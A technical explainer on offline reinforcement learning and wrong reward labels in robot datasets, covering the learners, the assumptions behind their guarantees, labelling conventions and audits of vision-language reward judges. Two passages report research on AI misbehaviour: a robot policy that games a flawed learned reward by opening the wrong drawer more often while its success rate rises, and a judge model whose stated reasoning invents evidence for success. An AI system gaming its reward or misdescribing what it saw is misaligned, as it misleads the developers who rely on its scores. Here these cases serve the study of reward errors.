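# How offline reinforcement learning copes with wrong or biased reward labels

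## Learning from a fixed dataset, and where the reward label enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that scores each step. In the usual, online form, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it has to learn a good way of acting solely from a fixed dataset of behaviour recorded from a person, a script or an earlier program. This suits tasks in which experiments are expensive or harmful. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, mention clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where real patients, customers and students would suffer from a bad experiment. Offline RL also suits robots that can break things.

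Every step in a fixed dataset carries a reward label, a number for how good the step was. Designers specify the goal through these labels, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that learners often produce good policies even when the labels are wrong. Several standard learners behaved well on many benchmark datasets after every label had been set to zero, drawn at random or flipped in sign. The paper attributes this partly to the learners' incentive to stay inside the data. Judging the finding requires knowing where the label enters each learner's calculations and what else in them shapes the policy.

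### Terms, with one robot as the example

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The *state* s is a record of the joint angles, the cup's position, and whether the gripper is closed at one moment. The *action* a is the motor command for the next fraction of a second. The *reward* r is 1 at the step that sets the cup down on the shelf, which also ends the task, and 0 at every other step. A dataset is a long list of entries (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.

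A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Whatever produced the data is the *behaviour policy*, even if it was really a mixture of several people and programs. The *return* adds up the rewards of a run, shrinking later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an arm that places the cup at step 3 gets a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, while one that takes until step 10 gets about 0.35. The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q(s, a) equals r plus γ times the expected value of V(s′). The *Bellman error* is the amount by which an estimate of Q fails to satisfy this equation.

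### Why actions missing from the data look good

Most offline learners estimate Q-values and derive a policy from them. The standard recipe, Q-learning, trains a neural network so that its output Q(s, a) comes close to the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the label plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. The trouble, as Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, explain, lies in the maximum. It runs over every action the arm could take, including those that nobody recorded.

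Suppose the arm holds the cup just beside the shelf. The recordings contain two actions from that state, a slow lowering with an estimated Q-value of 0.9 and a retreat with 0.5. No recording contains a fast sideways swing, but the network outputs a value for any input, and for the swing it happens to output 1.3, even though no return in this task can exceed 1. The maximum is then 1.3, so the target for the previous step becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, instead of the 0.81 that the recorded actions would have given. The error spreads back through the earlier steps of the recording in the same way, and the trained policy moves the arm toward the shelf and then makes the swing.

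Value estimates for unseen actions can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. An online learner would soon try the swing, knock the cup over and correct the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) stress in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner never gets that correction. They add that training evaluates unseen actions but never unseen states, because every s′ in the target comes from the record; unseen states become a problem later, when the policy runs. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the error on unseen actions "extrapolation error". When they ran an online algorithm on recorded data with no safeguard, it reached high performance only on some datasets of random behaviour. The overestimate appears even when every reward label r is correct.

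The two broad remedies are *behaviour regularisation*, which penalises or limits how far a policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and *pessimism*, which assigns low value to actions whose consequences are not in the data.

Jiang and Xie explain pessimism with a problem that has only one decision. In the cup example, suppose the dataset contains 400 attempts with grip A, of which 80% succeeded, and two attempts with grip B, both successful. The raw averages favour B. But the 95% confidence interval is about 0.76 to 0.84 for A and about 0.16 to 1 for B, so a pessimistic learner, which compares the lower ends, picks A. Let R(a) be the true success rate of a grip and R⁻(a) the lower end of its interval. If the intervals hold, the chosen grip's true success rate is at least its own lower end, which is at least the lower end for the best grip a⋆. The loss from choosing wrongly is therefore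 at most R(a⋆) − R⁻(a⋆). This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best grip, so large errors in the estimates for other, rarely tried grips don't affect it.

### Learners that stay near the recorded actions

In the formulas below, E[…] is an average over the recorded steps. The simplest learner is behaviour cloning (BC), plain supervised imitation:

maximise E[ log π(a|s) ].

Behavior cloning does not use the reward label r. A cloned policy performs about as well as whoever produced the data, and the purpose of offline RL is largely to do better than that.

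Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, keeps the imitation but weights it:

maximise E[ log π(a|s) · exp( (R − V(s)) / T ) ].

Here R is the recorded return from that step onwards, V(s) is a fitted average of such returns, and the temperature T sets how sharply the weights differ. The reward labels enter the formula through R and V, so they can only change how strongly the policy imitates each recorded action. Peng and colleagues derive the formula by solving for the policy that improves most on the behaviour policy while staying within a fixed statistical distance of it. The exact solution multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by the exponential weight, so an action with probability zero in the data keeps probability zero, whatever the labels.

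TD3+BC adds an imitation penalty to TD3, an online algorithm that trains one network (the critic) to estimate Q-values and another (the actor) to choose actions that score well on them. Fujimoto and Gu's change fits in a line:

maximise E[ λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ].

The reward label r enters only through the critic's training target. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Fujimoto and Gu introduced this division because the imitation term has a fixed maximum, while Q-values grow with the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every label by ten therefore does not change the balance between the two terms.

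Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids the dangerous maximum altogether. Its Q-network solves

minimise E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ],

and this is the only one of its three training losses that contains r. The maximum has given way to V(s′), which a separate network learns from recorded actions alone by *expectile regression*. That is a least-squares fit that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. If two recorded actions in a state occur equally often and have Q-values of 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary fit gives 0.5, while an expectile of 0.9 gives 0.74. As the expectile approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action the data contain. The last loss extracts a policy by weighted imitation, as in AWR, with Q − V in the exponent.

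### Learners that lower the value of what the data do not show

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, puts its safeguard into the Q-values themselves:

minimise α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² ].

The sum runs over all actions, and a′ comes from the current policy. The logarithm of summed exponentials behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimizing the first average lowers the values of whichever actions have high ones and raises the values of the recorded actions. The reward label r appears only in the second average, the ordinary Bellman error, and α sets the relative weight of the two. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α the learned value of a policy does not exceed its true value under the rewards in the dataset.

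Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to whole policies. Let f be any candidate Q-function and f(s₀, π) the value it gives to policy π at the starting state:

maximise over π the minimum over f of f(s₀, π), subject to 𝓔(f, π) ≤ ε.

The quantity 𝓔 is the mean squared Bellman error of f on the recorded steps, corrected for chance in the transitions, and it is the only place where r appears. The method scores each policy by the least favourable value function that still fits the data, then picks the policy with the best score. Where there are no data, the constraint restricts f only weakly, so the minimization can lower f there. Solving this problem exactly takes too much computation. The practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), alternates between finding the worst-case f for the current policy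 and shifting the policy's probabilities towards actions with high values under f.

Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measures a policy against the behaviour policy instead of on an absolute scale. The actor solves

maximise over π the average E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where f is the critic that minimises the same average plus β · 𝓔(f, π). The label again enters only through 𝓔, and β controls how much it matters. An actor that simply copies the behaviour policy scores exactly zero whatever the critic does, so the best actor scores at least zero. From this Cheng and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about the networks, that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any β from zero upwards. PSPI offers such a guarantee only for well-chosen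 settings.

### Conditioning on the return, and where the sorting blurs

The decision transformer (DT) of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, does without a value function. It uses a transformer, the network design behind language models, to predict the next action in a recorded sequence:

maximise E[ log π(aₜ | R̂₀, s₀, a₀, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ) ].

The *return-to-go* R̂ₜ is the plain sum of the labels from step t to the end of the recording, so the label is an input to the prediction. In the cup task, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful recording and 0 at every step of a failed one. At run time the user sets it to 1, and the network produces the kind of action that went with 1 in the data. *RvS* (2025), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), treats such methods as one family, supervised learning conditioned on goals or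 rewards, and reports that they are comparatively weak on random data.

AWR, TD3+BC and IQL count as behaviour-regularised, CQL, PSPI and ATAC as value-pessimistic, and DT as return-conditioned, with BC as the limiting case of pure imitation. These categories overlap. Fujimoto and Gu describe CQL's penalty as a way of keeping the policy close to the data through the value estimate. ATAC with β = 0 uses no reward and, as its inventors point out, resembles behaviour cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues group AWR-style methods with DT because neither repeatedly passes values back through the data. They found that such methods do very poorly on tasks that require joining the good parts of several mediocre recordings.

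Regularised and pessimistic methods can also differ in how well they account for where a policy leads over many steps. Jiang and Xie point out that limiting how far a policy departs from the behaviour policy at each step gives only weak control over where it ends up. If a policy can be at most 1.1 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any given action, the allowed ratio compounds to almost 14,000 over 100 steps. The exact method of Xie and colleagues scores a policy from the starting state onwards, so an action that seems harmless but later leads outside the data also lowers the score.

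Many newer learners use a diffusion or flow model as the policy. Such a model is a network that turns random noise into actions, and it can represent several distinct good actions for one state. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) lists BDPO, FQL, FlowQ and SSCP from 2025 and adds its own method, DriftQL. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) combines a one-step flow policy with IQL's value learning. *Decision Titan* (2026) gives return-conditioned learning a longer memory, and *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) extends the theory of PSPI to policies with their own parameters.

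Newer methods have not always scored higher. On D4RL, a standard collection of datasets that come mostly from simulated robots, Houssaini and colleagues list average scores of 76 for ReBRAC, 72 for DriftQL, 66 for FQL, 64 for IQL and 38 for BC. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC as a refinement of TD3+BC. On the giant-maze tasks of the newer OGBench collection, DriftQL scores highest, with 60, compared with 26 for ReBRAC and 4 for IQL. Although the policies have changed, r still reaches the actor only through the critic's target in DriftQL, as it does in TD3+BC. The evidence on wrong rewards comes mainly from the older methods, including ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and DT, which Li and colleagues tested.

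### What the guarantees assume

Proofs about these learners usually assume that the labels and transitions come from the task to be solved, meaning that r is the true reward for (s, a) and s′ is what the real environment would produce. If the labels come from some other reward function, the theorems still hold, but only for that function. Li and colleagues criticize the earlier theory because it guarantees good performance only when the recorded reward is the true one.

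Offline reinforcement learning also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that matters for the decision. If a full cup and an empty one look the same in the record, the same recorded state and action will sometimes lead to a spill and sometimes not, and the learner can only average the two outcomes.

The data must also cover what a good policy would do. Write d⋆(s, a) for the discounted share of its time that the optimal policy spends on the pair (s, a), and μ(s, a) for the share of that pair in the data distribution. *Single-policy concentrability* is the condition

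sup d⋆(s, a) / μ(s, a) < ∞,

where the supremum runs over all states and actions. If lowering the cup beside the shelf takes up 10% of the optimal policy's time and 1% of the data, the ratio there is 10. If the data can never contain the lowering, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. The size of the ratio matters as well: in the bounds that Jiang and Xie derive, ten times the ratio calls for ten times the data to reach the same accuracy.

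Without pessimism, the guarantees require this kind of coverage for every policy the learner might consider, which few real datasets provide. Pessimism reduces the requirement to one good policy. If the dataset doesn't cover the optimal policy, the guarantees still hold relative to the best policy it does cover. Coverage doesn't depend on the recorded reward labels, so a dataset can fully cover a good policy even if every label is wrong.

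The theorems also require the family of value functions to be rich enough in a technical sense, which deep networks aren't guaranteed to be. Jiang and Xie add that the deep-learning implementation of PSPI updates its values in the usual step-by-step way, so the proof no longer applies. An experiment with one of these learners therefore tests a related algorithm rather than the one in the theorem.

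## How robot data are gathered and how their reward labels go wrong

Most robot datasets come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the arm with a controller while a computer records camera images, joint positions and commands. Others come from trained policies that engineers run on a robot, often with someone ready to take over. The guarantees of offline RL assume that the recorded state contains everything that matters, that the transitions match what the robot will meet later, and that the data cover a good policy. Common collection methods break all three assumptions before anyone attaches a reward label.

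### Operators who know more than the record shows

The policies described so far mostly choose an action from the current recorded state, but people also use their memory. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that an operator's next move may depend on past actions, the history of the episode and the control device. Someone who has just missed a grasp from the left may try from the right, although the cameras show the same scene both times. Such behaviour is *non-Markovian*, meaning that the current state alone does not determine the probability of each action. An operator standing beside the robot may also see things the cameras miss, such as the back of a cup.

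Some learners need an estimate of how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) warn in *D4RL* that non-Markovian behaviour and missing information bias this estimate, especially in methods that use it to reweight recorded steps. They built this problem into some of their simulated data, where the maze controllers store which waypoints they have passed but the recorded state omits this information.

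Learned values can also be wrong when the operator acts on information missing from the record. Suppose an operator lifts wet cups more slowly, but the record doesn't show which cups are wet. If wet cups slip more often however they are lifted, slow lifts will end in more drops than fast ones, and the learner will assign slow lifting a low value. More data will not help, because the estimate for slow lifting still comes from wet cups, which are harder to hold. Developers often accept this risk. *π*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot policy trained on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, treats the robot's observations as a complete state but notes in a footnote that this is not true in general.

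### Unequal skill, pauses and rescues

For each task, Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and a separate set of 300 from six people, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The less skilled operators took longer. They can also miss grasps or move shakily, and people may solve the same task in different ways.

This breaks the assumption that the data came from a single behaviour policy that the network can represent. If half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that can only output one average action steers into it. A learner that stays close to the average operator's behaviour will also have about average skill, unless the reward labels separate good work from bad. In this study they barely could, because the label was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so in the labels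 a clumsy success differed from a clean one only in how long it took.

Operators also pause to look or think. A pause appears in the data as a run of nearly identical states, and a policy without memory that imitates it may stop there and never start again. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations was idling in 84.9% of its failures on one suite of tasks. Removing small movements from the data and making the robot commit to longer sequences of actions cut this to 3.5%, but could lower overall performance, presumably because some of the small movements were useful.

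Removing pauses also changes the data that remain. *SCAP* (2026) drops a step if every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.0001 metres. It then labels each remaining frame's action with the next remaining position, which the arm may have reached much later. One step in the dataset can therefore span a fraction of a second or several seconds, but the learner applies the same discount factor to both.

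Human rescues cause a different problem. When a policy fumbles and a person steps in to complete the task, the success raises the estimated value of the fumble. That estimate assumes the same outcome will follow again, but no one will be there to rescue the policy at run time. According to Gasgoo's *Boden AI Open-Sources 82.23 Hours…* (2026), a news report on a dataset of household tasks from the company Boden AI, 3,068 of the 3,347 episodes include at least one human takeover. People controlled 11.41% of the frames, in stretches that lasted 5.27 seconds on average. The dataset records who was in control in every frame, so a developer can separate human actions from the policy's. In *π*0.6*, the training procedure marks every human correction as a good action, which is reasonable only if the experts always correct well.

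### Where the recording stops

A recording can end because the task is over or because someone stopped the recorder. A *terminal* is a step that ends the task, so no further value follows and its training target is just r. A *timeout* ends only the recording, and the robot could have carried on, so the target should still be r + γV(s′). *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made this correction for online learners, and *SegBench-GC* (2026) notes that the D4RL datasets include timeout information for offline use.

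Robot datasets do not always distinguish attempts that ended with the task complete from attempts that someone stopped. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 600 demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by seven trained policies on 12 tabletop tasks. They cut successful attempts at the moment of completion and let failures run until the operator stopped them. The flag "done" is true on the last frame in both cases. On a failure it marks the operator's decision to stop, and they warn that this matters for offline RL. A learner that treats the flag as a terminal assumes that no further reward was possible, when the robot might, for example, have picked a dropped cup up again. How much harm this does depends on the sign and size of the rewards.

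The stopping rule also ties an episode's length to its outcome. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that a model can distinguish success from failure by a recording's length and the idle motion at its end, so they recommend matching or clipping lengths before training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports simulated tests with early stopping switched off for the same reason.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) pooled over a million recordings in *Robometer* and found that in some datasets, operators kept recording for several frames after the task was complete. They checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. Without such a check, a success label on the last frame rewards a robot for doing nothing.

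Datasets can also leave out terminals deliberately. The real-robot data in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) come from episodes of fixed length, but the recorded state does not include the time left. When a cube is far from its goal, the future return could be high early in an episode and low near the end. The dataset therefore sets no terminals by default, though users can switch them on.

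### Deleted failures and narrow starting positions

Published demonstrations are mostly successes. The best-known example is Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million real-robot demonstrations from many laboratories. To score it for *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave every original episode the top mark. Because these labels never vary, they carry no information about which actions are better.

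Deleting failures also distorts the transitions. Suppose a certain grip holds the cup in 50 of 100 attempts and the operator deletes the 50 drops, so the dataset shows 50 successes out of 50. Offline RL assumes that the recorded next states are a fair sample of what the environment does, but here only the lucky outcomes remain. Pessimism offers little protection, because 50 consistent examples make the estimate look certain.

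In Selvaraj and colleagues' data, 73.4% of the policies' attempts failed. None of the eight real-world benchmarks they compared released its attempts as a labelled dataset.

The guarantees also hold only if the data cover a good policy from the states where the robot will start. Lee and colleagues note that many datasets in Open X-Embodiment come mostly from a single scene and setup, and they took at most 1,200 episodes from each. In the study by Selvaraj and colleagues, the operator varied the objects' positions by hand, but nobody recorded those positions. A user therefore has no direct record of which starting positions the data cover, and a robot that starts elsewhere is outside the data's support from its first step.

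### One episode under four labelling conventions

Suppose an operator steering the arm tries to put a cup on the shelf, drops it, pauses and tries again. The table shows this episode as 12 steps, labeled in four common ways.

| Step | What happens | 1 on the last step | 1 on the last three steps | Cost of 1 per step | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reach for the cup | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.08, 0.17 |
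| 3 | Close the gripper | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Lift | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | The cup slips and falls back | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.42 |
| 6–7 | The operator pauses | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.50, 0.58 |
| 8 | Reach again | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | Close the gripper | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Lift | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.83 |
| 11 | Carry to the shelf | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| 12 | Set the cup down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

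Selvaraj and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to the last step and 0 to every other step, so the drop gets the same label as a useful reach. The drop lowers the return only by delaying the final reward. With γ = 0.9, the 12-step episode has a return of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, from the first step, whereas a clean run of six steps would have a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Deleting the two pause steps raises the 12-step episode's return to 0.39, although the operator did nothing better.

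Labeling each of the last three steps 1 gives the learner a more frequent signal but makes the labels inconsistent. The lift at step 10 gets 1 and the lift at step 4 gets 0, even if the two motions were identical. When the same state and action have two different labels, a learner can only average them.

*π*0.6* uses the reward of −1 per step. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps left before success, so it is −11 for this episode and −5 for the clean run. A failed episode gets a large negative reward on its last step. In a successful episode, each label equals the corresponding last-step label minus 1.

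Liang and colleagues use elapsed time to label expert demonstrations when they train Robometer, a model that estimates a robot's progress from video. Frame t of T gets the value t/T. In this episode, the labeled progress rises while the cup falls and keeps rising while the operator does nothing. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, object that such labels teach a model little about getting stuck or going backwards. Liang and colleagues partly compensate by adding clips that run in reverse, with falling progress values. Stopping the recording late also distorts the labels. If the recording runs for four more steps, setting the cup down gets 12/16, or 0.75, and the final frame, in which the robot is idle, gets 1.

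A dataset's documentation may not match the reward convention it uses. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for one robot dataset, *berkeley rpt converted externally to rlds*, describes the reward field as "Reward if provided, 1 on final step for demos". The dataset of *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) includes the same sentence, which comes from an Open X-Embodiment template, but stores a different reward at every step.

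### Who or what assigns the label

Three of the four conventions above depend on whether the episode succeeded, which is often judged by a person. In the data of Selvaraj and colleagues, one operator supervised three robot stations and sorted each attempt into successful, suboptimal or failed. Suboptimal attempts reached the goal but finished poorly, and their reward is recorded as 0. On the tool-insertion task, 43 of the 97 attempts that reached the goal were suboptimal. Their zeros are errors only if the designer doesn't care about a neat finish.

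In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) had one person judge 200 videos from public robot datasets, and 65 were too ambiguous to call.

Checking every attempt by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, to judge whether the robot did what it was instructed to do. These models can label failures as successes. In *VLAW* (2026), this happened too often when a VLM was prompted for a yes or no answer. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false successes. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes.

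Developers also reuse recordings by changing the task. Lee and colleagues took videos of successful episodes and had language models write other instructions that the robot's actions would fail or only partly fulfil. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is labelled a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts. Chen used similar methods and warns that they can produce wrong labels, because a shortened episode might still fulfil a shorter instruction.

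Relabelling also relies on the original instruction matching the video, but the instruction can be wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) proposes an automatic check for demonstrations in which the motion belongs to a different task. *ProcVLM* (2026) reports a manual audit of 92,465 recordings that software had divided into subtasks. A recording passed only if every description was right and every boundary was within a second of the correct time. About 77% passed in Open X-Embodiment, but only 33% in DROID, another large collection, where missing or vague instructions were a common cause of failure. Because the criterion is strict, a recording that failed may still have mostly correct labels.

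Finally, some steps have no label. Liang and colleagues leave progress blank for failed recordings because it is hard to say how far along a failed attempt was at each moment. Instead, they train their model to judge which of two recordings is better. Filling such blanks with 0 would make an unknown reward indistinguishable from no reward.

### How the errors differ

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the recorded label. *Random noise* adds an unpredictable amount that averages to zero, r̂ = r + ε, so its effect shrinks as data accumulate. A *constant offset* adds the same number to every label, r̂ = r + c, as when a dataset switches from last-step labels to a penalty of 1 per step. Whether an offset changes the best policy depends on how episodes end. *Reversal* flips the sign, r̂ = −r, for example when someone records penalties as positive rewards.

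Errors in success labels are often *one-sided*. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines 1,000 simulated episodes, 500 for each of two tasks, all flagged as successes. The actual failure rate was 47.6% on one task and 31.8% on the other. These rates reflect the disturbances chosen for the simulation, so they do not estimate how common false successes are in real datasets.

One-sided error is less harmful than it sounds if it strikes all behaviour equally. Suppose a judge accepts a share q of all failures and rejects a share m of all successes. A policy with success rate p then gets an average label of

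q + (1 − q − m) · p.

As long as q + m is below 1, a better policy still gets a higher average label. The errors shrink the difference between policies' average labels, so detecting it takes more data.

The effect of a wrong judgement also depends on how the reward uses it. Zhang and colleagues divide a task into steps and have a VLM decide when each step is complete, at which point the reward switches to the next step. A false acceptance makes the reward switch too early. If the VLM wrongly decides that the gripper holds the cup, for example, the robot is then rewarded for moving an empty gripper to the shelf. A false rejection keeps the reward on a step that the robot has already finished, which may only waste time if a later check gets it right.

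The most troublesome errors are correlated with who or what produced the data. In Selvaraj and colleagues' cable-clipping task, the policies failed all 270 attempts, while all 50 human demonstrations succeeded. A reward model trained on these recordings could get every label right by recognising human movement, without learning anything about cables. Two camera faults also affected every policy except one, so the images alone may reveal which policy was running. If a judge's mistakes depend on such features, q and m differ between kinds of behaviour, and a worse policy can get a higher average label.

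### How accurate learned reward models are

In one of the first broad audits, Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 episodes from real robots, including original, relabelled and shortened recordings. Each model received a video and an instruction and gave a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). A person had checked every reference score, and the team discarded episodes that failed. The best model, the team's own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.906, and the worst model by 1.607. Accuracy also varied with the source of the video. GPT-5's average error was 0.283 on one subset and 1.366 on another.

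They then trained a policy online on a real robot arm, using different sources of reward, and ran 20 trials per task. The policy initially moved a toy in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with human labels raised these rates to 75% and 90%. Training with rewards from RoboReward 8B raised them to 50% and 80%, and with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to 10% and 45%.

RoboReward 8B did less well on data collected by others. Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions and tested whether each model ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RoboReward 8B scored 0.47 and their own model, Robometer, scored 0.64. If there were no ties, the models would have ordered about 74% and 82% of pairs correctly.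 They also found that the smaller RoboReward 4B often gave the top score to attempts in which the robot picked up the wrong object.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. They had no model of their own in the comparison. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts made contact.

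All five models built to detect robot failures scored lower than the general models they were based on, though two of the gaps were tiny. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, while its base model scored 0.68. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the episodes in that test were failures. On a balanced sample, it labeled 28 of 30 successful episodes as failures.

The stronger general models tended to err the other way. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it often mentioned an ambiguity before the model answered "success". In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple appears in no later frame, but the model's reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl. The team read only a small share of the errors and had no fixed protocol, so their findings show how false successes can arise but not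 how often they do.

Newer models do much better on familiar robots. Chen's RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts with a type of robot in its training data. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, reached 93.3% with fewer images. *TOPReward* (2026) reports similarly strong results on 279 episodes from a cleaned set. But RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, slightly below its base model's, on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training. These tests also tend to leave out the hardest cases. Chen did not score the 65 ambiguous videos, and Navasardyan and colleagues dropped attempts marked suboptimal or nearly complete.

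When most attempts fail, even a judge with good accuracy can label many failures as successes. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and 23% of attempts succeed, about the share in the data of Selvaraj and colleagues. Out of 1,000 attempts, it labels about 177 successes and 177 failures as successes, so half of its success labels are false. At 95.2% accuracy, about one in seven would be false.

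Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, with Robometer's success estimate as the reward. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. In a related test, Robometer's own rule for declaring success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and 73% of real successes.

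Training against this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, which a developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% after training on the true outcome. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by scoring each attempt on edited images in which every object the instruction did not name was back in its starting place.

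Their robot learned online, but the same labels could do similar damage in a fixed dataset. Recordings of the wrong drawer would have high rewards, and a learner could imitate them without leaving the data support.

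## What each learner computes when the labels are constant, shifted or reversed

Some wrong labels are simple enough that we can calculate their effect from the learning rule alone. The calculations assume that the networks fit their targets exactly. Real networks do not, but the exact answer is a useful baseline. If a trained policy does much better than the calculation predicts, something other than the labels must explain it.

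### Every label set to zero

When every reward label is zero, the return R in advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is zero at each recorded step, and so is the fitted average V(s). The weight exp((R − V)/T) is then exp(0) = 1 everywhere, so the objective reduces to plain behavior cloning (BC). Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) give this derivation in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, where they study which datasets need an informative reward.

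Without rewards, IQL also reduces to BC, but the proof takes more steps because its values depend on one another. Q(s, a) is γ times the expected V(s′), and V(s) is an expectile of the Q-values in s, which always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Let M be the largest absolute value of V in any state. No Q-value can exceed γM in absolute value, so V cannot either, and M ≤ γM holds only if M = 0. Q − V is therefore 0 everywhere, and every weight is 1, as in BC. A trained network will leave small errors in Q − V, which the policy loss magnifies. Kostrikov and colleagues multiply Q − V by 10 on maze tasks and by 3 on walking tasks before taking the exponential, so an error of 0.1 changes a weight by a factor of 2.7 in the mazes and 1.35 in walking.

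TD3+BC is less predictable. A perfect critic would output zero, leaving only the imitation term. But the weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so if fitting errors leave Q-values of around 0.001, λ is about 2,500 and λQ again averages about 2.5 in size. Fujimoto and Gu introduced this division to cancel the scale of the rewards, but when every reward is zero, it magnifies noise. Only differences in Q-values between actions can move the policy, so the result may still be close to BC, but this isn't guaranteed.

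For CQL, Kumar and colleagues prove that an idealised version maximises

J(π) − α/(1 − γ) · E[D(π, μ)], where D(π, μ) = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1).

Here J is the return estimated from the recorded transitions, μ(a|s) is the fraction of recorded actions in state s that are a, and the average is over the states π visits. D is zero if π and μ agree and positive otherwise. If 80% of the recorded actions in a state are lifts and 20% are pushes, a policy that does each half the time has D = 0.56. When every label is zero, J is zero for every policy, so the best policy copies the recorded behaviour.

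The usual deep-learning version of CQL has a different penalty, log Σ exp Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a). This is the BC loss for a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp Q. Minimising it alone would make exp Q proportional to the recorded frequencies. But CQL also minimises the Bellman error, which pulls each Q-value towards the discounted value of the next step, so exp Q is only approximately proportional to those frequencies unless α is large.

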